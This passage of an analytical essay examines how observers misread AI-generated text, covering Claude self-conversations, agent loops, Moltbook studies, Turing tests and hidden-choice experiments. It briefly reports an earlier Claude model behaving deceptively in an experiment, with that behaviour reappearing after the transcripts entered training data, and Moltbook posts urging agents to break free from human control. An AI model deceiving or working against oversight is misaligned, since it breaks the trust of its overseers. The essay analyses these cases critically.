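The most common explanation is that conversation amplifies a small bias. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, a post by Scott Alexander, compares the conversations to having an AI repeatedly copy its own images, which usually ends in grotesque caricature. In *Claude Finds God*, a 2025 magazine interview with the Anthropic researchers Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, Bowman said he thought this explanation was about right. He suggested that later training teaches models to make conversations warmer and more curious, and that repeating this fifty times produces "mantras and spiral emojis". He had also noticed that copies of Claude could begin with almost any subject, but once they had exhausted it, they thanked each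 other for the discussion and grew more and more grateful.

Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, raised a good objection. If each copy exaggerates the other's mood, the conversation should become more and more manic, but it ends in calm. Kyle Fish added that the conversations pass through distinct phases. If the copies were amplifying only philosophy, the philosophy should keep getting deeper.

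Several biases acting together could produce such phases. Suppose that each reply is also 10% shorter than the message before it. A conversation that begins with 200-word messages will be down to messages of about eight words after thirty replies, however warm it has become. The apparent meditative silence could then be two polite speakers with nothing left to add. But if we can add a new bias for every phase, we can fit any sequence after the fact. A proper test would first measure the biases in single replies, then use them to predict the endings of long conversations.

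Amplification also doesn't explain where the bias came from. One possible source is the character that developers give a model in training. "The Void", an essay, argues that developers never fully defined this assistant character and that models fill the gaps with patterns from human writing. If so, the opening topic is not very surprising, because two speakers who know only that they are both AI systems with nothing to do resemble many science fiction characters, who often wonder whether they are conscious.

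The change between generations fits this account, because Anthropic trained each generation differently. But we can't tell from it which part of the training mattered. Bowman and Fish said that the Claude models differ in their pretraining data, their later training and the weight given to each part, so comparing them is nothing like a controlled experiment.

The Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen results count against any explanation that depends on something peculiar to Claude's character. But they are not fully independent of Claude, because Anthropic published its transcripts in May 2025, and later models may have learned from them or from the many articles about them. Bowman described a similar case, in which published transcripts of an earlier Claude model behaving deceptively in an experiment ended up in Claude 4's training data, and the new model showed some of the same behaviour.

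A third possibility is that the conversations express something the model values. Claude Opus 4 responded with wonder when Anthropic showed it the transcripts. It described the exchanges as joyous, if it had any experience at all, and concluded that they should continue. This is weak evidence, because the same training shaped both the conversations and the model's comments on them. What a model says about such subjects also depends on what it has just read. The six models that Lopez-Sola and colleagues surveyed agreed more often after their own dialogues that nature is conscious, and agreed less often that the world works mechanically.

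The copies' choices are better evidence of what they value than their comments are. When Anthropic let them end the conversation, they discussed consciousness, thanked each other and left before any blissful phase. Fish mentioned that the models may not want to enter that phase and may do so only because the conversation has to continue. The early endings count against the idea that Claude values the bliss itself, but it may still value the conversation that comes before. If Opus 4.1 valued bliss, that value was gone a generation later. Training can change values as well as habits, so the change doesn't rule out that Opus 4.1 valued bliss, but a trained habit would explain the same facts with fewer assumptions.

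Amplified bias and trained character are compatible explanations, and together they explain the most. Training gives the model a mild tendency, which becomes extreme as the model keeps reading its own output. Since halving that tendency can halve the final result, the disappearance of bliss need not reflect a deep change in the model.

### Debates on a set topic

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for endings specific to each model under more controlled conditions. Two copies of a model debated one of twenty controversial topics for twenty turns. One copy supported a statement on the topic, the other opposed it, and both received reasons for their side. These conversations are only partly unprompted because the researchers chose the subject.

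To see what remained once the subject was discounted, the researchers converted each reply into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic. They then gave each model A a separation score, using its final replies:

S(A) = min over B of { d²(A, B) / W(A) }

W(A) is the average squared distance of A's final replies from their own centre. d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between a final reply from A and one from another model, B. Ko and Geiping read a score above 1 as a sign that even the nearest other model's endings lie further away than A's own endings are spread. All eight models in this comparison scored above 1, from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. (One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, ran for only ten turns because of its cost.)

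Unfortunately, this score can hardly fail to be above 1. Imagine two models whose debates end in exactly the same two places, at −1 and +1 on a line. Each model's endings have an average squared distance of 1 from their centre. Pairing each ending from one model with each ending from the other gives squared distances of 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2. The score is therefore 2, although the endings are identical. In general,

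d²(A, B) = W(A) + W(B) + (distance between the two centres)²

so the ratio can't be less than 1. Five of the eight models scored about 2 or lower. Their endings may still be distinct, since a score can also be low when the nearest model's endings are packed more tightly than A's. But a score above 1 provides no evidence either way.

The other checks are more informative. On a plot of the replies, debates by different models started in the same region and then moved apart. They also moved apart when both copies were neutral discussants, so the opposing roles didn't create the difference. When the researchers repeated some of the debates with three random seeds, each model ended up in roughly the same region as before.

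Ko and Geiping also paired different models with each other. The partners tended to move towards one another's usual style, but GPT-4.1 nano changed easily, while Claude Haiku 4.5 changed little and led other models to comment on the conversation as it does. Anthropic independently found that half of the open-ended conversations between copies of Haiku 4.5 were mainly about the conversation itself. The habit appeared both with an assigned topic and without one, so it is much more likely to come from the model than from either experiment.

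### Agents that could do what they wanted

Szeider used a less restricted loop, in which agents carried notes and memories from one cycle to the next. He ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run, and sorted the eighteen runs into three patterns.

| Pattern | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a project | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| Running experiments on itself | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
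| Philosophising about its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

In one project, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 studied how ants find routes by following scent trails. It proposed a route-finding algorithm in which "negative pheromones" would mark bad paths, worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a simulation. It could not run code, so it went through the program step by step and reported four bugs.

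A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by writing to the operator about predictability. Instead, it began by reading its stored description of itself. It then wrote that the failed prediction was still consistent with its nature, an interpretation it could have given whatever it had done.

The wording of the system prompt probably influenced what the agents had in common. The o3 agent, for example, set itself the goal of building "a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration", and the phrase "continuous exploration" comes from the prompt. The prompt also described almost nothing except the agent, which made the agent itself a readily available subject. In eleven of the eighteen runs, the agent investigated itself. Without runs that used a different prompt, nobody can say how many would have done so anyway.

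The prompt can't explain the differences between models, because all six received the same one. GPT-5, o3 and Opus 4.1 each followed a single pattern in all three runs. If each run's pattern had been random, in the proportions shown in the table, the chance of at least three models repeating one pattern in all their runs would be about 3%. This figure makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is, because Szeider devised the patterns after seeing the runs, and his low temperature settings made repeated runs more alike. The boundaries between patterns are also loose, since he described the Grok project, a simulation of emotions, as having philosophical undertones.

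The operator's influence is harder to separate from the model's. Opus 4.1 wrote to the operator an average of 7.7 times per run and Sonnet 4 wrote 8.3 times, compared with 0.7 times for o3, so the operator had many more chances to steer the more philosophical models. In one run, Opus 4.1 connected its own nature to Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal proof. When the operator questioned this connection, the agent turned to scientific theories of consciousness instead. Later the agent described their exchange as a game, and the operator replied, "Not an infinite game since I'm mortal". The agent took up that remark and spent its final cycle on how finitude creates meaning. Runs with a silent operator, or one who gave every agent the same replies, would help separate the two influences.

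Szeider also loaded each of the eighteen histories into each of the six models and asked for an honest self-report of experience on a scale from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a mature human's). The same history could receive anything from 1 to 9 depending on the model, and the correlation between raters was only 0.23. GPT-5's histories averaged 1.0 when GPT-5 rated them and 7.3 when Sonnet 4 did.

It is unclear what such a rating could measure. A rating that measured something in the history should be roughly the same whichever model gave it, and a rating that measured something in the model should be about the same whichever history was loaded. GPT-5's ratings came close to the second pattern, with averages between 1.0 and 3.7. But Grok 4's ratings averaged 1.0 with its own histories loaded and 9.3 with Sonnet 4's. Across all models, histories from Sonnet 4 had the highest average rating, about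 7, and those from o3 had the lowest, about 2.5. So both the text and each model's habits in answering this kind of question affected the ratings.

### What repeatability is evidence of

A result that recurs across runs, as Haiku 4.5's commentary and o3's projects did, is evidence of a stable disposition. Someone who knows the model can predict roughly what it will do in a similar set-up. This helps developers, who need to know how an agent will behave when its instructions run out.

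Repeatability is very weak evidence about intelligence, because unintelligent processes also have stable dispositions. The rule at the start of this section reaches 80% every time, but a person who turns every dinner conversation to sailing is just as predictable, and is intelligent. In the Bayesian terms used for the Indus script, repeatability is about as likely with intelligence as without it, so observing repeatability barely changes the odds of intelligence.

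A single run could provide better evidence if it contained something people could check. The o3 agent claimed to have designed a new algorithm that avoids dangerous paths. Someone could search for earlier versions of the idea, repair the simulation and test the algorithm. A good result would be some evidence even if the agent had produced it only once, while returning to ants in every run would not make a bad result any better.

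## Why observers misjudge generated text

Someone who comes across a striking piece of machine text rarely sees the system prompt or has other runs for comparison. They read the text with habits they learned from human writing and conversation. Experiments since the 1960s show several ways those habits mislead.

### Meaning that the reader supplies

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described the best-known early case in *ELIZA* (1966). His program searched each sentence a user typed for keywords and put part of the sentence into a stock reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", it matched the pattern "you ... me", kept the word in between and produced "What makes you think I hate you". When it found no keyword, it printed a prompt to continue or reused something the user had typed earlier.

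ELIZA's most famous script imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can ask about anything without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, although the program had no reason. Weizenbaum reported that some of them were very hard to convince that they weren't talking to a person. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

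These are anecdotes, but Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) measured a similar effect in *On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit*. They took sentences such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" from two websites that put randomly chosen, impressive-sounding words into grammatical frames. In the first experiment, 280 students rated ten such sentences from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). The average rating was 2.6, and 27% of the students gave an average of 3 or more. In a later experiment, people found the random sentences more profound than plain statements such as "Newborn babies require constant attention".

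The rating scale probably inflated the first result, since four of its five points describe a sentence as at least somewhat profound. The comparison with plain statements is better evidence because people rated both kinds of sentence on the same scale. Craig Dalton objected in a commentary that a reader can find something worth thinking about in a sentence that nobody meant. He is right, but that insight comes from the reader and is not evidence about the process that produced the sentence. The late stages of the Claude conversations, with their talk of cosmic unity, use much the same vocabulary as Pennycook's sentences, so how deep they seem is poor evidence about the process that produced them.

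### Judging by manner

People also judge a conversation partner by tone and style. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a version of the imitation game Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator messaged a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was the person. An interrogator who couldn't tell them apart would choose the program half the time.

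| Program | Instructions | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Play a detailed character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Play a detailed character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Pass as human | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Pass as human | 36% |
| ELIZA | None (fixed rules) | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Pass as human | 21% |

The character was a rather introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Adding it doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without changing the model itself. Interrogators spent much of their time on small talk and often gave the other party's style as the reason for their choice, so a change of style could greatly affect their judgments.

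ELIZA's result is even harder to explain as a judgment of intelligence, because this 1960s keyword-matching program did about as well as GPT-4o, which can write working code. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, some interrogators took ELIZA for a person because its replies seemed too unhelpful to come from a modern AI system, which they expected to be knowledgeable and polite.

People who often use language models for writing can detect machine text very well. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks Are Accurate and Robust Detectors of AI-Generated Text*, asked people to classify 300 non-fiction articles, half written by people and half by language models. Readers who seldom used such models did little better than guessing. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong on only one article, even though some of the machine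 articles had been paraphrased or otherwise altered to disguise their origin. The frequent users noticed words that models use often, such as "testament" and "crucial", as well as general qualities such as formality and a lack of originality.

Five people are a small sample, and an article gives a reader more evidence than five minutes of chat, but the result shows that practice can correct one of the errors in the Turing test. It doesn't correct the other, because recognising a machine is a different task from judging what it can do. An experienced reader can identify where a text came from without knowing whether its source could solve a new problem. The word "crucial" may help a reader recognise a model's explanation of a proof even when the explanation is correct. In chess, analysts catch players who secretly use a computer partly because the moves are too good.

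### Text that seems to be typed

Chat programs usually display a reply a few words at a time, as the model produces it. This looks like someone composing a message, and a pause can look like hesitation. But a standard language model does about the same amount of computation for each token, whether the token is "the" or the answer to a sum. A pause in mid-sentence is more likely to come from a busy server. (A pause before the reply can reflect real work, because some models first write reasoning text that the user may not see.)

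Research on response delays has produced mixed results. In *Faster Is Not Always Better*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2018) found that people judged a customer service chatbot more humanlike when it waited longer before more complex messages than when it replied almost instantly. A later study by the same group found that slow replies appealed to people new to chatbots but put off experienced users. In *Slow Response Times Undermine Trust in Algorithmic (but Not Human) Predictions*, Efendić, Van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) found that people expected a slow prediction to be less accurate if it came from an algorithm, but not if it came from a person.

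None of these experiments tested word-by-word display, and seeming human is not the same as seeming intelligent. The idea that word-by-word display makes a model seem cleverer is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Researchers could easily test it directly by showing people the same reply all at once, after a delay or word by word, and asking how capable the system seems.

### The posts that people share

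Even a careful reader can reach the wrong conclusion if someone else has chosen what they read. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, analysed 226,938 posts from the first two weeks of Moltbook, the discussion site for AI agents. Suppose that one post in 10,000 contains something uncanny, such as a plea not to be switched off, purely through chance variation in what models write. The expected number of such posts is then

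226,938 / 10,000 ≈ 23

If the posts are independent, the probability that none of them is uncanny is about one in seven billion, so anyone who searches the site for an uncanny post will find one.

Sharing then changes the proportions. Suppose people share half of the uncanny posts but only one in 100,000 ordinary posts. About eleven uncanny posts and two ordinary ones would circulate as screenshots. Someone who sees only the screenshots would see about five uncanny posts out of every six, when the true share is 0.01%.

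A single striking transcript is hard to judge without knowing how many ordinary ones there were, so a count that includes the ordinary cases is more informative. For example, Anthropic found that consciousness came up in all 200 conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4. How rare an output is matters less when people can check it, as with a correct proof of an open problem, because random variation in wording hardly ever produces such a proof.

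### What people saw on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and works like Reddit, except that only AI agents are supposed to post. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that people install on their own computers. The owner can describe the agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md. Moltbook provides files with instructions for the agent to visit the site at regular intervals, read the feed and decide whether to post or comment. So the agents are unprompted only in the sense that nobody is supposed to choose the topic of each post.

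Within days, agents on the site were discussing their own consciousness, publishing manifestos against humanity and apparently planning a private language. They had also founded a religion, Crustafarianism, whose first post read, "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain." Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity", and Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, compared it to the start of an AI takeoff in science fiction.

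*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) says that AI agents developed governance, an economy and organised religion within three to five days, though it also concludes that the agents were much less social than they seemed. Its evidence for these institutions was a count of keywords, which can show that agents talked about government but not that they governed.

Keyword lists can also be very broad. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) reported that 68.1% of distinct messages from the first three and a half days contained language about identity or the self. Holtz's list for this theme includes "think", "feel" and "experience", so "I think this would work" counts as such language. Li's list for anti-human posts includes "humans are", which would match a post saying that humans are welcome.

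The site's scores were also a poor guide to what the agents cared about. The four highest-scoring posts that Zhang and colleagues found urged agents to break free from human control or used similar rhetoric. Three of them had more than 700,000 points, though the dataset contained only 27,269 agents. Another post on the site described a flaw in the voting system and included code that sent fifty votes at once, which suggests how a score could grow so large. Three of the four top posts also came from accounts that Li had identified as part of a comment farm. Those accounts and one other produced about a third of the comments in the first part of Li's data. When more than one of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically twelve seconds apart.

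### Looking for people behind the posts

Investigators soon found signs that people were responsible for some of the most famous material. As Li recounts, the security company Wiz discovered that Moltbook had left its database open and that about 17,000 people controlled its 1.5 million registered agents. The news site 404 Media found that outsiders could post as any agent. Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that several viral screenshots either came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that never existed.

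These findings discredit particular screenshots but don't reveal how much of the rest came from people. Li tried to estimate this from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person who tells it to post will do so at odd times. For each account with at least five posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

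For example, gaps of 4, 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours have an average of 4 hours and a CoV of about 0.16. Gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 12, 0.5 and 7.2 hours have the same average but a CoV of about 1.2. Li treated accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. By this standard, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear. These percentages apply to only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts, because the others hadn't posted often enough.

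Li then looked for the first post on each of six themes that had attracted attention, checked the timing of the account that wrote it, and compared how common the theme was before and after the site shut down temporarily for security reasons.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in the theme's share after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
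| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

No theme began with a clearly autonomous account, but this is weak evidence against the claims of emergent religion and consciousness. Li could classify only four of the six first accounts. Even if human influence had nothing to do with who started a theme, four classifiable accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones with probability 0.847⁴, or about 51%.

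The first post to contain a keyword also needn't be the source of later posts that contain it. The earliest post about consciousness appeared on 28 January and discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Holtz found only 44 posts on the site that day. Thousands of later agents could have raised the subject without reading that post, since models often bring it up in other settings.

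A decline in a topic or phrase after the shutdown also does not show that humans wrote the earlier posts containing it. Phrases such as "my human" declined more sharply than talk of consciousness did, yet Li attributes those phrases to the site's own suggestions. Advertising made up a larger share of posts after the restart, which would reduce the share of most other subjects whoever wrote about them.

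The timing measure has more basic problems. A regular schedule doesn't show that an agent chose what to say, because an owner can schedule posts or write detailed instructions in the personality file. An agent that nobody touches can also post irregularly. If it wakes every four hours but posts on a random half of its visits, its CoV will be about 0.71, which falls in the unclear range. The shutdown, which lasted about 68 hours by Li's dates, can also distort the measure. If it interrupts a run of twenty posts from an agent that posts every four hours without fail, the run will have eighteen gaps of 4 hours and one of 68. The CoV is then about 1.9, so the method would count a perfectly regular agent as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second but doesn't mention removing the shutdown gap.

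Li tested the method mainly against the site's shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first, but elsewhere attributes a rise in regular posting after the restart to autonomous agents returning before the human operators. Li also gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, which conflicts with the paper's own dates, and records 101 comments on 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline. Even if the irregular accounts returned first, this might only mean that their owners were paying attention.

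Timing also had almost no relationship with content. Accounts with irregular timing were no more likely than other accounts to use promotional language, report a completed task or make a show of being an AI. Li interprets this to mean that timing and content capture different kinds of human involvement. That is possible, because the content measure was crude. But if people had written the posts from irregular accounts and models had written the others, the two sets of posts would probably differ somewhat in content.

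Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, another possible sign of human involvement. They take this as indirect evidence that people run most agents interactively. A simpler possibility is that an agent on someone's laptop stops when the laptop is closed. Neither the daily cycle nor the timing measure can establish how many of the posts people wrote. Li's doubts about the viral stories are reasonable, but the main evidence for them is the open database and the fake screenshots.

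### Instructions and models

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examines how the site's instructions affected the agents' behavior. The study covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the first forty days, and identifies six changes to the instructions from archived copies of the files. The earliest change, a limit on comments, had no visible effect, but the other five coincided with large shifts in the agents' behavior.

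| Date | Change in the instructions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Visit every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Share of posts with any comment fell from 90% to 32% |
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first day | Average first-day actions fell from 33 to 4 |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Such posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
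| 25 February | A puzzle before posts become visible, and looser rules on following | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day |
| About 1 March | A new checklist, with a warning against posting out of habit | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

The change on 5 February is another problem for Li's method because it came in the middle of Li's data. An agent that obeyed both versions would have switched from long gaps to short ones and so looked less regular. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that 99 of the 100 busiest long-lasting agents had irregular timing, although programs almost certainly ran them, given their gaps of seconds or less. Their measure included comments, which Li left out, but their result still shows that a program can easily act in irregular bursts.

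The paper divides the agents' behaviour into instruction-driven behaviour, which changed when the files did, and model-driven behaviour, which stayed the same throughout. The number of posts, for example, was instruction-driven. Model-driven behaviour included an agreeable tone, similar vocabulary in different communities and similar self-descriptions. Of all the agents, 62% described themselves in terms of AI or technology.

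This distinction is useful, and the instructions clearly mattered, but the evidence for individual effects is uneven. No group of agents kept the old instructions for comparison. The fall around 1 March, for instance, came just after a surge and left the number of posts higher than before 25 February. The fall in first-day activity coincided with a wave of new accounts that posted little except token transactions. Such accounts would lower the average number of comments whatever the instructions were.

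Surviving six changes doesn't prove that a habit comes from the model either. None of the changes told agents to describe themselves differently, so they had no reason to change their self-descriptions. Most post authors (91.4%) never commented under their own posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues list this as model-driven, but they also point out that the checklist didn't tell agents to look for replies until March, a few days before their data ended. To tell whether the model or the instructions explain the habit, someone would have to run different models with the same instructions and the same models with different instructions.

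### Signs of a society

Other studies compared Moltbook with human communities and found some of the same statistical patterns. By October 2026, De Marzo and colleagues had collected more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. A few posts drew a huge number of comments, while most drew few or none. The rate of new comments fell roughly in inverse proportion to a post's age, so a ten-hour-old post received comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. Researchers have found similar patterns on Reddit and Twitter.

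As with Zipf's law, the pattern could have another cause. A feed that favours recent and popular posts will make attention to each post fade as the post ages and concentrate attention on a few posts, whoever is reading. Holtz makes a similar point about the network of replies, in which agents were on average about three steps apart. If thousands of agents reply to the same few popular posts, they will be close together in the network even if no two of them ever hold a conversation.

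The measures that depend on conversation look much less human. Holtz found that 93.5% of comments received no reply and that 34.1% of messages were exact copies of others. The copying probably explains why a few words dominated the text more than they do in ordinary English, with a Zipf exponent of 1.70 compared with about 1. In the five studies that measured it, the share of connections that went both ways ranged from about 1% to 20%, depending on the period and the data, compared with typically 20% to 60% on human platforms.

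De Marzo and colleagues also found a difference in upvotes that is harder to explain. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, upvotes grew as the number of comments raised to the power 0.79, so ten times as many comments would bring only about six times as many upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that agents seldom upvoted because the checklist didn't tell them to. But a general reluctance to upvote would reduce votes in discussions of every size without changing the exponent. De Marzo and colleagues tested and rejected four other explanations, including downvotes and the author's popularity. The difference lasted for eight months, whereas some patterns from the first weeks disappeared.

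*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim of social behaviour, reporting that agents enforced norms. In February, automated posts for trading a token flooded the site and eventually made up 57% of the posts in the dataset. The researchers found 886 posts discussing the flood in communities unrelated to tokens, 305 of them complaints. One agent wrote that its feed was "90% JSON blobs", meaning blocks of computer data.

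The models can't simply have memorised the complaints from training, because the complaints concern an event that began after Moltbook opened. But people have complained about spam online for decades, and a model can apply a familiar complaint to a new case. The complaints also made up only about 0.03% of all posts, so readers who saw a selection of them would overestimate the agents' concern. "Enforced" is also too strong a word, because a complaint enforces a norm only if it has some effect, and the large fall in token posts came after the site changed its instructions.

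Feng and colleagues also concluded that upvotes encouraged agents to post more, but their data don't establish this. They calculated what share of each agent's posts came after its most popular one. Among agents with above-median reputation scores, this share ranged from about 60% at the top down to 35%. If an agent's most popular post were equally likely to come anywhere in its history, slightly less than half of its posts would come afterwards on average. The share for the most popular agents is a little above this baseline, and the share for many others is below it. Early posts may also have received more votes because more agents were active then.

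The comparison between posts and stated personalities is more convincing because it included a null model, which paired posts with the descriptions of randomly chosen agents. In the null model, 5% of pairs scored above the similarity threshold, compared with 5.8% of real pairs. An agent's description of itself therefore gave almost no indication of what it would post about.

### What the agents contributed

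Models almost certainly wrote most of the varied text on Moltbook. De Marzo and colleagues note that people couldn't have directed so many individual interactions, and half of first comments arrived within a minute. The agents also responded to what was happening on the site, for example by complaining about token spam. They had a few real exchanges. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 0.5% of discussions reached at least three levels of replies, and that less active agents gave reasons in their comments somewhat more often than the busiest ones.

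The agents' interest in their own nature probably comes from the models too. Moltbook encouraged it by suggesting that agents discuss life as an agent, but only about 2.5% of posts matched the wording of the site's suggestions. Szeider's agents and the copies of Claude turned to the same subject under different instructions. The interest is therefore more likely to come from training than from anything that developed on Moltbook, and ordinary posts about consciousness can be explained without a human author. This doesn't settle whether people started the religion, and neither does the timing data.

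The most useful evidence of ability on Moltbook may have been the post about the voting flaw. As with the o3 agent's algorithm, people could check the claim, and Zhang and colleagues describe the code as working. But a person could have found the flaw and had an agent post it, and readers can't tell from the post alone whether that happened.

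## How the visible text differs from the computation behind it

Even when we know that a language model wrote a text, as in the conversations between copies of Claude, the text can be misleading about the computation that produced it. A model can write that it has made a choice when it hasn't, and it can settle on a word well before writing it. Researchers discovered this by rerunning or altering the computation, because the finished text can look the same whether or not these things happened.

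### Twenty questions without an object

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A chatbot asked to think of the object will usually say that it has. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argued in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that it hasn't. In their account, the model makes each answer consistent with its earlier ones, which rules out some objects but leaves many possible. If the player gives up, the model names an object that fits its answers.

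Any user can test whether a model has chosen an object in a game of twenty questions. Many chat programs have a button that discards the latest reply and generates another from the same point in the conversation. The user asks the model to reveal its object, notes the answer, and presses the button several times to get new answers. A person who had chosen a lamp would say "lamp" every time, but the model will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers just as well.

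*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) uses a stricter version of the test. The user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE". After that reply, the model's state depends entirely on the instruction and the word "DONE". The experimenter then replays the game at temperature 0, so every replay is identical up to the question asking for the number, and raises the temperature only for the final reply. If the replays produce 7, 3 and 8, the differences must have arisen in that reply. The paper uses "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice already existed. People can make the same mistake when one of Szeider's agents explains why it picked a topic, if they treat the explanation as evidence that the agent already had that reason when it chose.

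Regenerating an answer can provide evidence that a model hadn't fixed its choice beforehand, but it can't prove that the model had. If a model names a lamp 80% of the time, ten regenerations will all produce a lamp about 11% of the time. A model may also give the same answer every time because it strongly favours that answer when asked, as many models do when they compare time to a river. At a temperature of 0, the test reveals nothing. Shanahan and colleagues also noted that a program could let the model record an object in a hidden note, which would fix the choice.

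Tufino (2026), in *Demystifying the oracle*, turned the test into a classroom game in which students can return to any earlier question. In one game, the answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash described a man-made, relatively small object, and the game ended with a lamp. The player then went back to the question about size and generated sixteen answers, fourteen yes and two no. When the player continued from a no, the later answers described an object that transported people and had four wheels, and the game ended with a car.

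The split over size is weak evidence by itself, because someone thinking of a chair might also hesitate over "relatively small". The ending is stronger evidence, because nobody thinking of a lamp would say it carried passengers.

### Measuring the missing choice

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test on seventeen models. They told each model to think of a number from 1 to 10 and then, in separate conversations, asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2 and so on, with 200 trials per question. If a model has fixed a number before the question and answers honestly, the probabilities of a yes must satisfy

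P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

Eleven of the models had totals below 0.05, so they said no to almost every number, including the one they had supposedly chosen. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models were instead answering whether a guess was likely to be right, and any particular guess has only a one-in-ten chance. The models said yes most often to 7, which is also a favourite among people asked to pick a number.

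A few totals were close to 1, including 0.98 for a small Llama model and 1.085 for one version of GPT-4o. This doesn't show that those models had chosen a number, because a model that answers yes a tenth of the time for each of the ten numbers would also have a total of 1. The GPT-4o version had a total of 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20, whereas a model with a fixed number would have a total of 1 for both ranges. A total far from 1 isn't quite conclusive either, since a model could have a number and lie about it, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

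Their other main experiment is less convincing. Two models answered up to 250 questions per game comparing a secret object with other things, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant or lighter than a cat. A game failed when none of the sixty objects on the researchers' list could fit all the answers. GPT-4o-mini failed all 200 games, after about 41 questions on average, while GPT-4o completed 13.5% of its games. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of a stable hidden object. But when they told GPT-4o the object at every step, it still completed only 21% of games, and 27.5% when they also gave it the correct rankings of all the objects. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from trouble with the comparisons or with the number of questions, not from the lack of a hidden object.

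Playing a guessing game can take more work without choosing an object first. A person thinking of a lamp only has to compare each question with the lamp, whereas a model that hasn't chosen an object has to check each new answer against all its earlier ones. A model that falsely claims to have thought of an object may therefore still have done a lot of work.

The test also applies to stories. In the Llama sample, Aisling says that she sees the children, as if the author knew who they were. Someone could regenerate the rest of the story twenty times from that line. If the children turned out to be ghosts in some versions and hostages in others, the model was not keeping a secret about them. (Many novelists also begin without knowing how the story will end.)

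### A rhyme chosen in advance

A model can make a choice early that isn't visible in the finished poem. In March 2025, Anthropic published research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second line had to make sense after the first and rhyme with it.

The model could have improvised that line about hunger and looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written a line that led there. The researchers expected improvisation. Reading the poem couldn't show which method the model used, because both can produce the same words.

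The researchers therefore looked inside the network. Their method breaks its activity into features, which are patterns that tend to appear when the text involves a particular word or idea. Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break after "grab it", before the model had written any of the second line.

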